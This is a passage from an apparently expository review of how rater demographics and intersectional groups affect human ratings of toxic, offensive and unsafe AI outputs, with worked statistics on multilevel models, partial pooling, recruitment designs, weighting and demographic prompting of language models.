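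The first test used new texts but raters whose other ratings the model had already seen. Demographics improved the predictions a little, and the identification number improved them much more. Once the model had the number, adding demographics made no substantial difference. Orlikowski and colleagues then tested the model on people whose ratings it had never seen, where the identification number could not help because a new number carries no information. Demographics made almost no difference for these people either, although they could have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women without a degree tend to rate.

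To find out why demographics had helped with familiar raters, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data with people who shared a common combination. Nearly all of the improvement came from people with unique combinations. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, and the model can learn her personal habits from it. This is a particular risk for research on intersectional groups, because combining many characteristics with few raters can leave one person in a group, and her habits may then be mistaken for the group's.

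The result for new raters is weaker evidence than it first appears. A model trained on ratings from only about a hundred people, as in the safety data, has little chance of learning how four characteristics combine, even if they matter. The raters were also all in the United States. Orlikowski and colleagues note that an earlier study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the opposite, that demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse. Still, Orlikowski and colleagues saw the same pattern in all five datasets, including one with almost 1,500 raters.

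An analysis of chatbot ratings supports the same conclusion. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored their answers from 0 to 100. Raj (2026) used *PEBS*, a method for adjusting a reward model to individual raters, to fit a straight line for each of 1,394 people that converts the reward model's score into that person's own. The line's slope measures how strongly the person's scores respond to the reward model's, and its offset measures how generous the person is in general. Raj tested whether the slope or offset varied with age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English.

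Of these twelve possible relationships, only the one between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variance in offsets. Offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so if men and women were equally numerous, their averages would differ by about three points. Raj concluded that demographic groups cannot replace individual adjustment. The analysis gives no results for combinations of characteristics, so an interaction effect could have gone unnoticed. It also concerns how people use the scale, and two people with the same slope and offset may still prefer different answers.

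Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, did look at combinations. They analysed four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language, using multilevel models that give each rater and each text its own baseline. The models also included up to 19 rater characteristics, several hundred text features, and interactions among them. Because this produces thousands of possible effects, the researchers pulled small or uncertain ones strongly towards zero and counted an effect only if its 90% interval excluded zero.

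In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had an effect on its own. An earlier analysis of one of them, on offensiveness, had reported such effects. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the effects disappeared because the new model gave each rater a baseline. The offensiveness dataset's 13,036 ratings come from only 262 raters, so its effective sample size is much smaller than the number of ratings.

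In the hate speech dataset, neither age nor political ideology had a detectable effect on ratings on its own, but the two interacted. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. This is a real example of single-attribute results concealing a difference between intersectional groups.

A large search can easily mislead. The analysis of the same dataset also suggested that Hindu raters responded differently to texts full of slang, misspellings and foreign scripts. But Maurer and colleagues found that more Hindu raters than usual had happened to receive such texts, and had mostly rated them as not hateful.

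Attitudes held up better than demographics in the other two datasets. In one, with 4,309 raters from many countries, Maurer and colleagues split the raters into two similar halves and analysed each separately. How much a rater valued protecting the vulnerable was the only characteristic with an effect of its own in both halves. Only about half of all the effects found appeared in both, even though the texts and instructions were identical.

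In the remaining dataset, which Kumar and colleagues had collected, the only characteristics with consistent effects were whether the rater was comfortable seeing the comment and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Being LGBTQ+ was not among them, but this hardly contradicts the earlier odds ratio of 1.64. Someone who finds a comment toxic will usually want it removed, so a model that includes the rater's view on removal already has most of the information that the rater's identity could add. Maurer and colleagues also used three samples that together made up about 16% of the data, which makes modest effects harder to detect.

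Some ratings are unpredictable because people are inconsistent. In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. In PRISM, the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of such pairs. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the median was 37%.

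These medians probably exaggerate the problem. Only 20% of all similar pairs in PRISM were that far apart, which suggests many raters had very few pairs. In PluriHarms, some pairs differed in ways that justified different scores. Among prompts with the same meaning, 29% of paired scores were more than 15 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics barely predicted which raters were inconsistent. These data therefore give developers no basis for discounting one group's ratings as noisier than another's, although the main analysis covered only 97 people, too few to show much about small groups. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and discarding the other half reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

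### How groups can differ when identity predicts so little

The variation in a set of ratings has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between group averages} + \text{average variance within groups}$$

Studies that compare averages measure the first part, while individual prediction depends on how large it is relative to the second. Suppose two groups of equal size have averages $d$ standard deviations apart, where the standard deviation is that of people within a group. Each average lies $d/2$ from the overall average, so the variance between groups is $d^2/4$. The variance within groups is 1 in the same units. The share of variance that group membership explains is therefore

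$$\frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4} = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4}$$

A gap of 0.25 standard deviations explains only about 1.5% of the variance. The table applies this formula to the main results above. The figures are approximate because the formula assumes equally sized groups and roughly bell-shaped distributions, and because some studies compared single ratings while others compared each person's average.

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores higher | Variance explained |
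|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, harm of images (Rastogi and colleagues) | 0.18 | 55% | 0.8% |
| Black and White raters, harm of images (Rastogi and colleagues) | 0.25 | 57% | 1.5% |
| LGBTQ+ and other raters, toxicity of comments (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.27 | 58% | 1.8% |
| Women and men, generosity of scores (Raj) | 0.27 | 58% | 1.8% |
| Black and White raters, offensiveness of anti-Black posts (Sap and colleagues) | 0.30 | 58% | 2.2% |

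The study that concluded demographics were of little use found gaps of nearly the same size as the studies that reported group differences. Raj wanted to predict individuals, and 1.8% is negligible for that purpose because knowing a person's gender would reduce the typical error in guessing their offset by less than 1%.

The same gap can matter a good deal to a developer deciding what to block, because a small shift in a group's average reaction produces a larger proportional difference in how many people react most strongly. Suppose 10% of one group finds a type of image harmful enough to complain about, and another group's reactions are 0.25 standard deviations stronger. About 15% of the second group would complain, a 50% higher rate.

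A study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, however many items each person rated. A study with 20 people per group, as in DIVE, would miss most such gaps.

Averages over many items also hide the cases where identity matters most. Black and White raters were 34 points apart on the "lynching tree" conversation, and ethnicity explains about 11% of the variance in their answers, several times as much as in any row of the table. Even so, guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be wrong for about a third of the raters.

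### Using identity as a stand-in for viewpoint

These results support using identity to decide whom to recruit and to check whether a crowd's verdict depends on who was in it, but not to infer what a particular person wants. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the score at which Perspective counts a comment as toxic. Setting a separate threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while setting one for each person improved it by 86%. A personal threshold based on 20 comments may partly fit noise in that person's answers, so the 86% could be an overestimate, but the difference is large.

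Attitudes predict ratings better than demographics do, but Sap and colleagues recommend collecting both. A developer who balanced the crowd by attitude and stopped recording identity could get the right mix of views on free speech and racism but no Black raters. The crowd would then have nobody to notice a slur or an allusion that only Black people tend to recognise. Even if attitudes predicted ratings accurately, members of a group would still have a claim to be asked about remarks aimed at it, including when they disagree among themselves.

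This is a reason to spend a limited budget unevenly. Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women from different backgrounds rate texts that contain slurs against women, and using fewer raters for uncontroversial texts. A developer could do the same for an intersectional group by finding the few hundred items most likely to affect it and asking many of its members about them. DIVE spreads each group's ratings evenly over 1,000 images, which is better for measuring general tendencies.

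Keeping a stable identification number for each rater also helps later analyses separate individual habits from group tendencies. The demographic details stored with it need care, because the unique combinations that Orlikowski and colleagues found could allow someone to recognise a rater in a published dataset. Members of small intersectional groups are the easiest to recognise. Goyal and colleagues had an outside company manage their raters and received only pseudonymised ratings.

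Quotas need the most caution because one member is a poor guide to a group, even if a panel with one member from each of 30 groups looks representative. Suppose a group is on average 0.25 standard deviations stricter than everyone else. A randomly chosen member would still be more lenient than the average outsider about 40% of the time. The average of five members would be more lenient than the average outsider about 29% of the time, and the average of 50 about 4%.

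## Estimating small groups with multilevel models

A few raters give an unreliable estimate of their group's average, but a developer can also use the other raters' answers. Suppose raters score a model's answers for harm from 0 to 100. The average over all raters is 50, while four raters from one intersectional group average 70. A developer who ignores groups will assume that this group's true average is also 50, and so disregard the four members' answers. A developer who estimates each group alone will report 70, although four other members might easily have averaged 55. Partial pooling gives an estimate between 50 and 70, which starts nearer to 50 when the group has few raters and moves toward the group's own average as more are added.

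### How much weight a group's own average gets

The partially pooled estimate is a weighted average of the group's own mean $\bar{y}$ and the overall mean $\mu$:

$$\text{estimate} = \omega\,\bar{y} + (1-\omega)\,\mu, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

The weight $\omega$ (omega) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $n$, the number of raters in the group; $\sigma$ (sigma), the standard deviation of individual raters within a group; and $\tau$ (tau), the standard deviation of the groups' true averages around the overall mean. Since $\sigma^2/n$ is the squared standard error of the group's average, $\omega$ is the share of the variance in observed group averages that comes from real differences between groups rather than chance.

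Let $\tau$ be 5 and $\sigma$ be 20. With four raters, $\sigma^2/n$ is 100, so $\omega = 25/125 = 0.2$ and the estimate is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54. The table shows the result for larger groups that also average 70. The last three columns show each approach's typical error across many groups of that size.

| Raters in group | Weight $\omega$ | Partially pooled estimate | Error, ignoring groups | Error, each group alone | Error, partial pooling |
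|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 54 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 62 | 5 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 1.9 |

The formula has the same effect as adding $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 16$ imaginary raters to the group, who all give the overall average of 50. With four real raters out of the resulting 20, the group's own average gets a fifth of the weight, and the group would need 16 real raters for that to reach half.

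With four raters per group, estimating each group separately produces twice as much error as ignoring groups altogether. Partial pooling produces slightly less error than ignoring them. Its advantage is largest for medium-sized groups, where both simpler methods make sizeable errors.

A simulation study of health data, *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, found a similar pattern across 192 intersectional groups. In large samples, such as 260 people per group, almost every method that allowed for interactions was more accurate than adding up the effects of each characteristic. In small samples, such as 26 per group, adding up the effects beat most of those methods, but not the multilevel model. Estimating every group separately did poorly.

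### Where the between-group variance comes from

The partially pooled estimate for a small group depends heavily on $\tau$, which nobody knows in advance. For the four raters who averaged 70, the estimate is 51 if $\tau$ is 2, 54 if it is 5 and 60 if it is 10.

A developer can estimate $\tau$ with the correction that Lum, Zhang and Bower derived for the variance between groups, but the estimate is imprecise unless there are many groups. Suppose there are 30 groups of 20 raters, and the observed variance between groups is 45. Subtracting the squared standard error, which is 20, leaves 25, so the estimate of $\tau$ is 5. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 8, so the right weight for a group of 20 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.75. With only two or three groups, the data hardly constrain $\tau$.

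Many analysts therefore use Bayesian models, which start from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The model then updates the prior with the ratings and averages over the values of $\tau$ that remain plausible. The prior has little effect on the estimate for a group of 1,000 raters, but one that assumes small differences between groups can largely determine the estimate for a group of four.

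### Crossed effects and larger relatives

The formula above assumes one score per rater. In most labelling projects each rater judges many items and many raters judge each item, so every rating belongs both to a rater and to an item. Statisticians call these crossed effects. A multilevel model gives each rater and each item its own term:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_{\text{ethnicity}} + b_{\text{gender}} + c_{\text{ethnicity, gender}} + u_i + v_j + e_{ij}$$

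Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s score for item $j$, $u_i$ is how strict that rater is in general, $v_j$ is how harmful raters generally find that item, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. Without $u_i$, the model would count 350 ratings from one strict person as 350 separate pieces of evidence that the person's group is strict. Without $v_j$, a group that happened to receive the most harmful conversations would look strict.

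The three demographic terms let the model use data from larger, overlapping groups to make estimates for a small group. All Indigenous raters help to estimate the ethnicity term for Indigenous women, and women of every ethnicity help to estimate the gender term. Data from the four Indigenous women are needed only for the interaction term $c$, which is the group's departure from the sum of the other two terms.

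Suppose the four raters who averaged 70 are Indigenous women. Suppose also that Indigenous raters score 6 points above the overall average of 50 and women score 4 points above it. Adding these separate effects predicts 60 for Indigenous women. If interactions have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 10-point gap between the four women's average and this prediction gets a weight of 9/109, or 0.08, and the estimate is about 61. Pulling the group towards the overall average gave 54.

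*A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach because a group's true average is probably closer to the sum of the separate effects than to one overall mean. The paper notes that nobody has yet tested this rigorously in simulations. Its example uses invented blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 groups, formed by two sexes, three ethnic groups and four levels each of education, income and age. A conventional regression with every interaction would need 384 coefficients, whereas the multilevel model needs 13 and a single variance that describes all the interactions.

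In that example, the separate effects account for 91% of the variance between groups. The remaining variance between groups is 0.80, compared with 90.27 between individuals in the same group. By the weight formula, the estimate for a group of ten people would include 8% of the group's departure from the additive prediction, and a group would need 113 people for its estimate to include half. A small group's estimate in such a model therefore comes almost entirely from data on groups that share some of its characteristics.

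### What the safety ratings show

Homan and colleagues applied multilevel models to 101,286 safety ratings from 252 raters. The raters judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the first two of three phases, raters in the United States and India judged subsets of 990 conversations. In the third, 104 American raters judged all of the other 350. Raters answered between 16 and 24 questions about each conversation, and a single "unsafe" answer made their overall rating "unsafe".

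The models place each rating on an underlying scale of perceived danger, with two thresholds that separate "safe" from "unsure" and "unsure" from "unsafe". One unit on this scale is the standard deviation of the variation not explained by the rater, the conversation or the other predictors. The null model contains only a term for each rater and each conversation. The additive model includes ethnicity, gender, age, education and phase, and the intersectional model adds interactions between ethnicity and each of the other four.

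| Model | Marginal R² | Conditional R² | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0.588 | −56,412 |
| Additive | 0.281 | 0.604 | −47,374 |
| Intersectional | 0.297 | 0.604 | −47,349 |

Marginal R² is the share of variance that the demographic terms and phase explain, while conditional R² also counts the terms for individual raters and conversations. The expected log score measures how well a model predicts ratings it was not fitted to, and a higher score is better.

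The intersectional model predicts only slightly better than the additive one. With 49 more coefficients, its marginal R² is 0.016 higher and its conditional R² is the same. Its log score improves by 25, but this total is spread over tens of thousands of ratings, so the model assigns a typical new rating about 0.03% more probability.

However, that comparison is a weak test of whether interactions exist. It hides one rating at a time, so the model still estimates how strict a person is from their other ratings. Demographics can add little to that estimate, as Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found with their identification numbers. Hiding all of a person's ratings at once would test the group terms more directly.

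The null model's log score is probably much lower because the model covers about a fifth more raters. Forty-four raters did not report their ethnicity, and standard software drops such raters from any model that includes ethnicity. Since the log score is a sum over ratings, the extra raters alone would lower the null model's score by about a fifth, which is roughly the difference in the table.

### South Asian and East Asian women

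The table below shows the chance that a typical rater with a degree will call a typical first-phase conversation unsafe, calculated from Homan and colleagues' published coefficients. The last column shows what the model would predict for women without the interaction.

| | Men | Women | Women, without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 13% | 13% |
| South Asian | 13% | 34% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 11% |

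The interaction for East Asian women is −0.77 on the underlying scale, with a 95% interval from −1.46 to −0.08. For South Asian women it is 0.45, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.04, so the data are also compatible with no interaction. The crowd included only 24 East Asian and 46 South Asian raters of all genders. The paper describes East Asian women as 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but that figure comes from the interaction term alone, which measures how the gap between women and men differs between East Asian and White raters.

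Homan and colleagues also conclude that ethnicity matters only in combination with other factors, but their additive model contradicts this. In that model, South Asian and Indigenous raters were more likely than White raters to flag conversations and East Asian raters were less likely, with all three intervals excluding zero. These effects shrink in the intersectional model because each ethnicity coefficient there describes only men with a degree in the first phase. Many of the South Asian raters may have lived in India, and the models have no term for country, so the effect for this group may partly reflect a difference between countries.

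One sentence in the paper says that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but the tables show the opposite, with older raters flagging fewer conversations.

### Ten Indigenous raters

The paper's boldest claim is that Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school are "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White raters to call content unsafe. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. At the lower end, less education would make Indigenous raters slightly more lenient relative to White raters, and at the upper end the effect would be implausibly large.

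About a fifth of all raters had no education beyond high school, so the same share of the ten Indigenous raters would be two people. The estimate could then easily reflect how strict one or two individuals were.

The figure of 3.12 is also hard to interpret. It is the exponential of another interaction coefficient, 1.14, which compares the effect of education among Indigenous raters with its effect among White raters. In a logistic regression, this exponential would be an odds ratio, but these models use a different curve, the probit, so it can't be read that way.

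The model gives a 94% probability that the education effect is positive, but this is weak evidence because the model contains 56 interaction terms. If none of these interactions existed, about six terms would still reach 94% in one direction or the other by chance, and six did. The strongest interaction, which concerns age among East Asian raters, has a probability of 99.9% and is harder to dismiss.

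Partial pooling would have weakened the claim. Homan and colleagues' models partially pool individual raters and conversations, but estimate each demographic interaction separately, with only a fixed prior pulling it towards zero. If the interactions had a typical size of 0.3, the paper's threshold for a large effect, the weight formula would reduce the coefficient from 1.14 to about 0.15, and the 3.12 to roughly 1.2.

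The prior was weak. The paper reports a Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, centred on zero with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5. Some published coefficients reflect only the prior, because there were no data to estimate them. The interaction between being multiracial and the second phase, for instance, has an estimate of zero and an interval from −3.3 to 3.4. A scale of 2.5 would have produced an interval from about −8 to 8, so the group terms seem to have had a narrower prior than the paper states, with a scale near 1. Even that prior is wide enough for data from two or three people to produce a very large estimate.

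Another finding about Indigenous raters has better support. For the 656 conversations that experts graded by severity, the model estimates that an Indigenous rater's chance of choosing "unsafe" rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters. Each person rated both mild and severe conversations, so differences in personal strictness largely cancel out. The interval excludes zero, although the estimate is based on only ten Indigenous raters. The paper's abstract also describes South Asian raters as particularly sensitive to severity, but the interval for that effect includes zero.

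### When categories are too small to name

Homan and colleagues merged some ethnic categories to protect raters' privacy. Their "Other" category has seven people: four who identified as Middle Eastern or North African, two who preferred not to state their ethnicity and one who chose "other". They report that this group was 2.6 times more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe", and call the difference robust. But the interval runs from 0.89 to 8.28. It is also unclear what the result means, because the seven people have no identity in common.

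The "Indigenous" category combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander raters. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that this hides large differences in language, culture and experience, but preferred it to leaving Indigenous people out. Aroyo and colleagues planned the third phase around a few broad categories to make recruitment and analysis easier, and they expect finer ones to reveal further differences.

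Merging is an extreme form of pooling, because it assumes that the merged groups do not differ at all. A multilevel model can instead give the four Middle Eastern and North African raters their own term and pull it strongly towards the average of all ethnic groups. The developer can then publish only results that cover enough people to protect their privacy. The analysis still uses the finer categories, and a later study with more raters can build on them.

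### What partial pooling hides

Partial pooling lowers the average error over all groups, but it can make the estimates for a particular group consistently too high or too low. Suppose the group in the opening example has a true average of 70. If a developer repeatedly sampled four of its members, the unpooled averages would be too high about as often as too low. The partially pooled estimates would centre on 54 and would almost always be far too low. Even if all four raters gave the maximum score of 100, the estimate would be only 60, so a developer who investigates only groups with estimates above 60 would never investigate this one.

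With four raters, partial pooling is more accurate than the group's own average unless the group's true average is more than about 12 points from the overall mean. If $\tau$ really is 5, only about one group in 70 would be that far from the mean. But developers usually study small intersectional groups because they worry that one of them may be.

Evans and colleagues explain that shrinkage, the pull of estimates towards the mean, protects researchers from false discoveries, which matters when they compare hundreds of groups, but can also make a true interaction undetectable when the group is very small. They advise checking whether the smallest groups all belong to the same minority, since the model will then make that minority look closer to average than it is. *A Multilevel Analysis of HIV Care Outcomes Across Age, Race, and Housing*, a study of American women veterans, gives a similar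 warning about its estimates for Hispanic women, because their groups had fewer than ten members.

Pulling a group's estimate towards the sum of its separate ethnicity and gender effects reduces this bias if the group is unusual because of its ethnicity or gender. It does not reduce the bias if only the combination is unusual, as in the case Crenshaw described. A model fitted to data on White women, Black men and very few Black women would have predicted nothing unusual about Black women at General Motors.

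Readers cannot tell from an estimate alone how much of it comes from the group's own ratings. A group of 400 raters who average 54 and a group of four who average 70 both have a partially pooled estimate of 54. The 95% interval runs from 52 to 56 for the large group and from 45 to 63 for the small one. A developer who sees only the two estimates might conclude that the groups have the same preferences.

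The interval also depends on the assumption that the group resembles the others. It contains the true value for 95% of groups on average, but far less often for unusual ones. With four raters, it would contain a true average of 60 only about 65% of the time, and a true average of 70 almost never.

The safest practice is therefore to publish the estimate and its interval with the group's own average, the number of raters and the weight given to that average. In the example, that would be an estimate of 54 (45 to 63), based on four raters who averaged 70, with a weight of 0.2. Readers can then see that the group's own ratings contributed only a fifth of the estimate, and that a group with an ordinary estimate may have a high average. Twelve more raters from the group would raise the weight to 0.5.

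## Recruiting more raters from small groups, or simulating them

Partial pooling makes better use of a small group's few raters, but only more raters from that group can show how the group differs from everyone else. With a fixed budget, each extra rater from one group means one fewer from another. Some developers try to avoid this tradeoff by having a language model answer in place of the missing raters.

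### Three ways to spend a budget of 1,000 raters

Suppose a population consists of ten intersectional groups, which make up 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 2% of it. A developer can pay 1,000 raters and wants to know how many people consider a reply unsafe. In one of the 2% groups, half the people would call it unsafe, compared with 10% in each of the other nine groups.

Recruiting in proportion to the population brings in 20 raters from the evenly split group, while recruiting equal numbers from every group brings in 100. A third design recruits more raters from the groups whose estimates would otherwise be least certain. Answers vary most in an evenly split group, so this design recruits 236 raters from that group and about 85 from each of the others, which gives all ten groups the same margin of error. The table shows the 95% margins in percentage points.

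| Design | Raters from the split group | Margin, split group | Margin, largest group | Margin, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | 20 | ±22 | ±3.4 | ±1.9 |
| Equal numbers per group | 100 | ±10 | ±5.9 | ±2.5 |
| More where uncertainty is greatest | 236 | ±6.4 | ±6.4 | ±2.7 |

Equal recruitment more than halves the margin of error for the small group and increases the margin for the whole population by only about half a point. The third design reduces the small group's margin further, but the developer has to know beforehand how divided each group is. A small pilot may mislead, because five raters from an evenly split group can all agree by chance, which makes it seem that the group needs few more raters.

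Recruiting equal numbers from each group becomes less useful as the number of groups grows, since 1,000 raters divided among 30 groups leaves 33 in each. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of DIVE's 30 groups and paid them $22.50 each, about $16,000 in total. They limited the study to men and women because the recruitment platform might not have enough people of other genders for every combination of age and ethnicity. They also recruited only people who had agreed to see harmful content. These people may be harder to upset than other members of their group, and recruiting more of them would not correct this.

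### Weighting back to the population

Under equal recruitment, the split group makes up 2% of the population but 10% of the raters. Its answers would count five times too heavily in a figure meant to describe the whole population. Post-stratification corrects this by giving each rater a weight:

$$w = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the raters}}$$

Members of the split group get a weight of 0.2, and members of the largest group get 3. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies this method to crowds of raters. It copies ratings from under-represented groups until the dataset has the right proportions, so a developer can train on the result without changing the training method.

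Unequal weights cost precision because the result depends heavily on the raters with large weights. If answers vary about equally in every group, a standard approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

For the population as a whole, the 1,000 equally recruited raters give estimates about as precise as 570 raters recruited in proportion to group size would. The third design's raters give estimates about as precise as 480 proportionally recruited raters would.

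Weighting cannot make up for missing raters. If a crowd of 1,000 includes only five members of the split group instead of 20, giving each a weight of 4 restores the group's proper influence on the overall figure. But the estimate for the group itself still comes from five people, with a margin of about 44 points. Software that treated the weighted ratings as 20 separate people would wrongly report a margin of 22.

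Weighting cannot represent a group if nobody from it took part. In that case, pollsters often use multilevel regression with post-stratification. This method uses a multilevel model to estimate the missing group's responses from those of people with some of the same characteristics, then weights each group's estimate by its share of the population.

Weights and quotas also need the right population figures. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) draws a panel of raters by lottery, subject to population quotas, and trains a model on the panel's preferences. Another version keeps all the raters and weights them by their chance of selection. The quotas match each characteristic separately, so a panel of 50 women from ethnic group A and 50 men from group B would meet quotas of half women and half group A but include no women from group B. Quotas for each combination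 of characteristics would prevent this, but they require population figures for each combination, which many countries do not publish in a common form.

Even with perfect figures, a group with 2% of the population has 2% of the influence after weighting, so it can still be outvoted. If the developer leaves out the weights, the group has 10% of the influence, but only because the developer divided the population into ten groups.

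### More raters or more ratings from each

Members of rare groups are expensive to find, so it is tempting to ask each one for many ratings. The design effect limits how much those ratings add, but another rating usually costs less than another rater. Let $c$ be the cost of recruiting one rater, measured in ratings, and let $\rho$ be the share of variation that comes from stable differences between people. For a given budget, the estimate of the group's average is most precise when each rater gives

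$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}$$

ratings. With $\rho = 0.2$, that is 10 ratings each if recruiting a rater costs as much as 25 ratings, and 20 each if it costs as much as 100. It makes sense to ask more of raters who are hard to find, but only twice as much when they cost four times as much to recruit.

The developer must also decide how many items to cover. If 100 members of a group give 50 ratings each, their 5,000 ratings could cover 1,000 items with five ratings each, which helps show which kinds of items trouble the group, or 50 items with 100 ratings each, which gives a fairly precise estimate of how the group rates each item.

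When developers compare two AI models against human judgements, the best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depends on the metric. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more ratings per item helped most with metrics that measure the size of a model's errors, while more items helped most with a metric that counts wins. With average error as the metric, a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in all. Repeating such a test for each of 30 groups would take 750,000 ratings.

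*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that the best number of raters per item on a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis allowed for different sets of raters working on different batches. Even with 20 raters per item, drawn in proportion to the population, a group making up 2% of the population would have no rater on about two-thirds of items.

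### Using a model's errors to decide whom to ask

In prediction-powered inference, a language model cheaply rates every item, and a developer uses human ratings of some items to correct the resulting estimate. For example, if the model's average rating for a group is 2.0, but members of the group gave the items they rated scores averaging 0.3 higher than the model's, the simplest version of the method gives a corrected estimate of 2.3. The method works even when the model is biased, as long as there are enough human ratings to measure the bias.

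*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, March 2026) added a way of choosing whom to ask. Half of a budget of 200 human ratings goes to randomly chosen pairs of text and rater. A second, smaller model learns from these how the language model's errors vary with a rater's demographics. The remaining ratings come in batches, mostly from people for whom the smaller model predicts large errors. Each human rating gets a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection, which stops the extra ratings from distorting the estimates.

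Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on ratings of how polite emails are and how offensive Reddit comments are, with GPT-5.2 as the language model. People aged 50 and over were the hardest age group to predict. The table shows averages over 20 trials, with errors in percentage points.

| Task and method | Human ratings, 50 and over | Error, 50 and over | Average error, three age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
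| Politeness, model alone | 0 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Politeness, random selection | 9.2 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Politeness, adaptive selection | 12.2 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, model alone | 0 | 27.9 | 20.1 |
| Offensiveness, random selection | 21.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Offensiveness, adaptive selection | 25.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Human correction made a large difference on offensiveness, and choosing the raters adaptively added little. The oldest group benefited slightly, but the average error rose. For people aged 18 to 34, the error on offensiveness rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points, although they supplied almost as many ratings as before (85 instead of 87). The likely cause is the unequal weights, which reduce precision here as they do in post-stratification.

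Adaptive selection does not always collect more ratings from minorities. Compared with random selection, it raised the number of ratings from Black raters from 28.8 to 34.3 on politeness but lowered it from 9.0 to 6.8 on offensiveness. With only nine in 200 under random selection, the first 100 offensiveness ratings would include four or five from Black raters, which is very few for learning how well the language model predicts this group's ratings.

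In a further test, on sarcasm, GPT-OSS-120B was least accurate for Black raters. Adaptive selection collected 38% more ratings from them, and the error for this group fell from 8.7 to 8.2 points. In two other datasets, the language model's errors did not differ detectably between groups, so adaptive selection had no basis for favouring any group. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend checking for such differences after the random phase, but this check is least reliable for the smallest groups.

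Mehrotra and colleagues also acknowledge that they analyse gender, age and education one at a time and leave intersectional groups to future work. Analysing combinations would need a larger budget, and the model that predicts errors would have few examples of each combination. The method places more of the work on people whom language models already represent badly, and they say that developers should tell these raters about this and pay them accordingly.

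In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) suggest applying a similar idea to content moderation. They measure which reviewers a model resembles least, so that a platform could send uncertain cases to those reviewers.

### Asking a model to answer as a member of the group

Demographic prompting replaces the human raters with a language model. The developer tells the model, for example, that it is a Black woman aged 25 to 29 with a college degree, and asks it to rate an item from that perspective.

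Rastogi and colleagues tried this on DIVE with a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open model. They compared its scores with human scores using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.024 without demographics in the prompt and about 0.23 with the group's age, gender and ethnicity. Ignoring ties, the model put about 51% of pairs of images in the same order as the human raters without the demographics, which is close to chance, and about 61% with them. Adding example ratings made no consistent difference.

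This improvement is weak evidence that the model learned what distinguishes one group from another. The correlation rose by about 0.2 for every gender, age band and ethnicity, to between 0.21 and 0.26. Any prompt that improved the model's ratings in general could have had the same effect. A better test would be whether the prompt for Black women predicts their ratings better than the prompt for White men does.

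Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on rating politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They scored how closely each model's distribution of ratings matched the human group's, with 1 being a perfect match. Without a demographic profile, most models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

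Among the instruction-tuned models, the profiles slightly improved the match with White raters and men, but worsened it with Black raters, Asian raters and women. Black women fared worst. On offensiveness, telling the model to answer as a Black woman lowered its match with Black women by 0.087, equivalent to moving 35% of its ratings one step further from theirs on the five-point scale.

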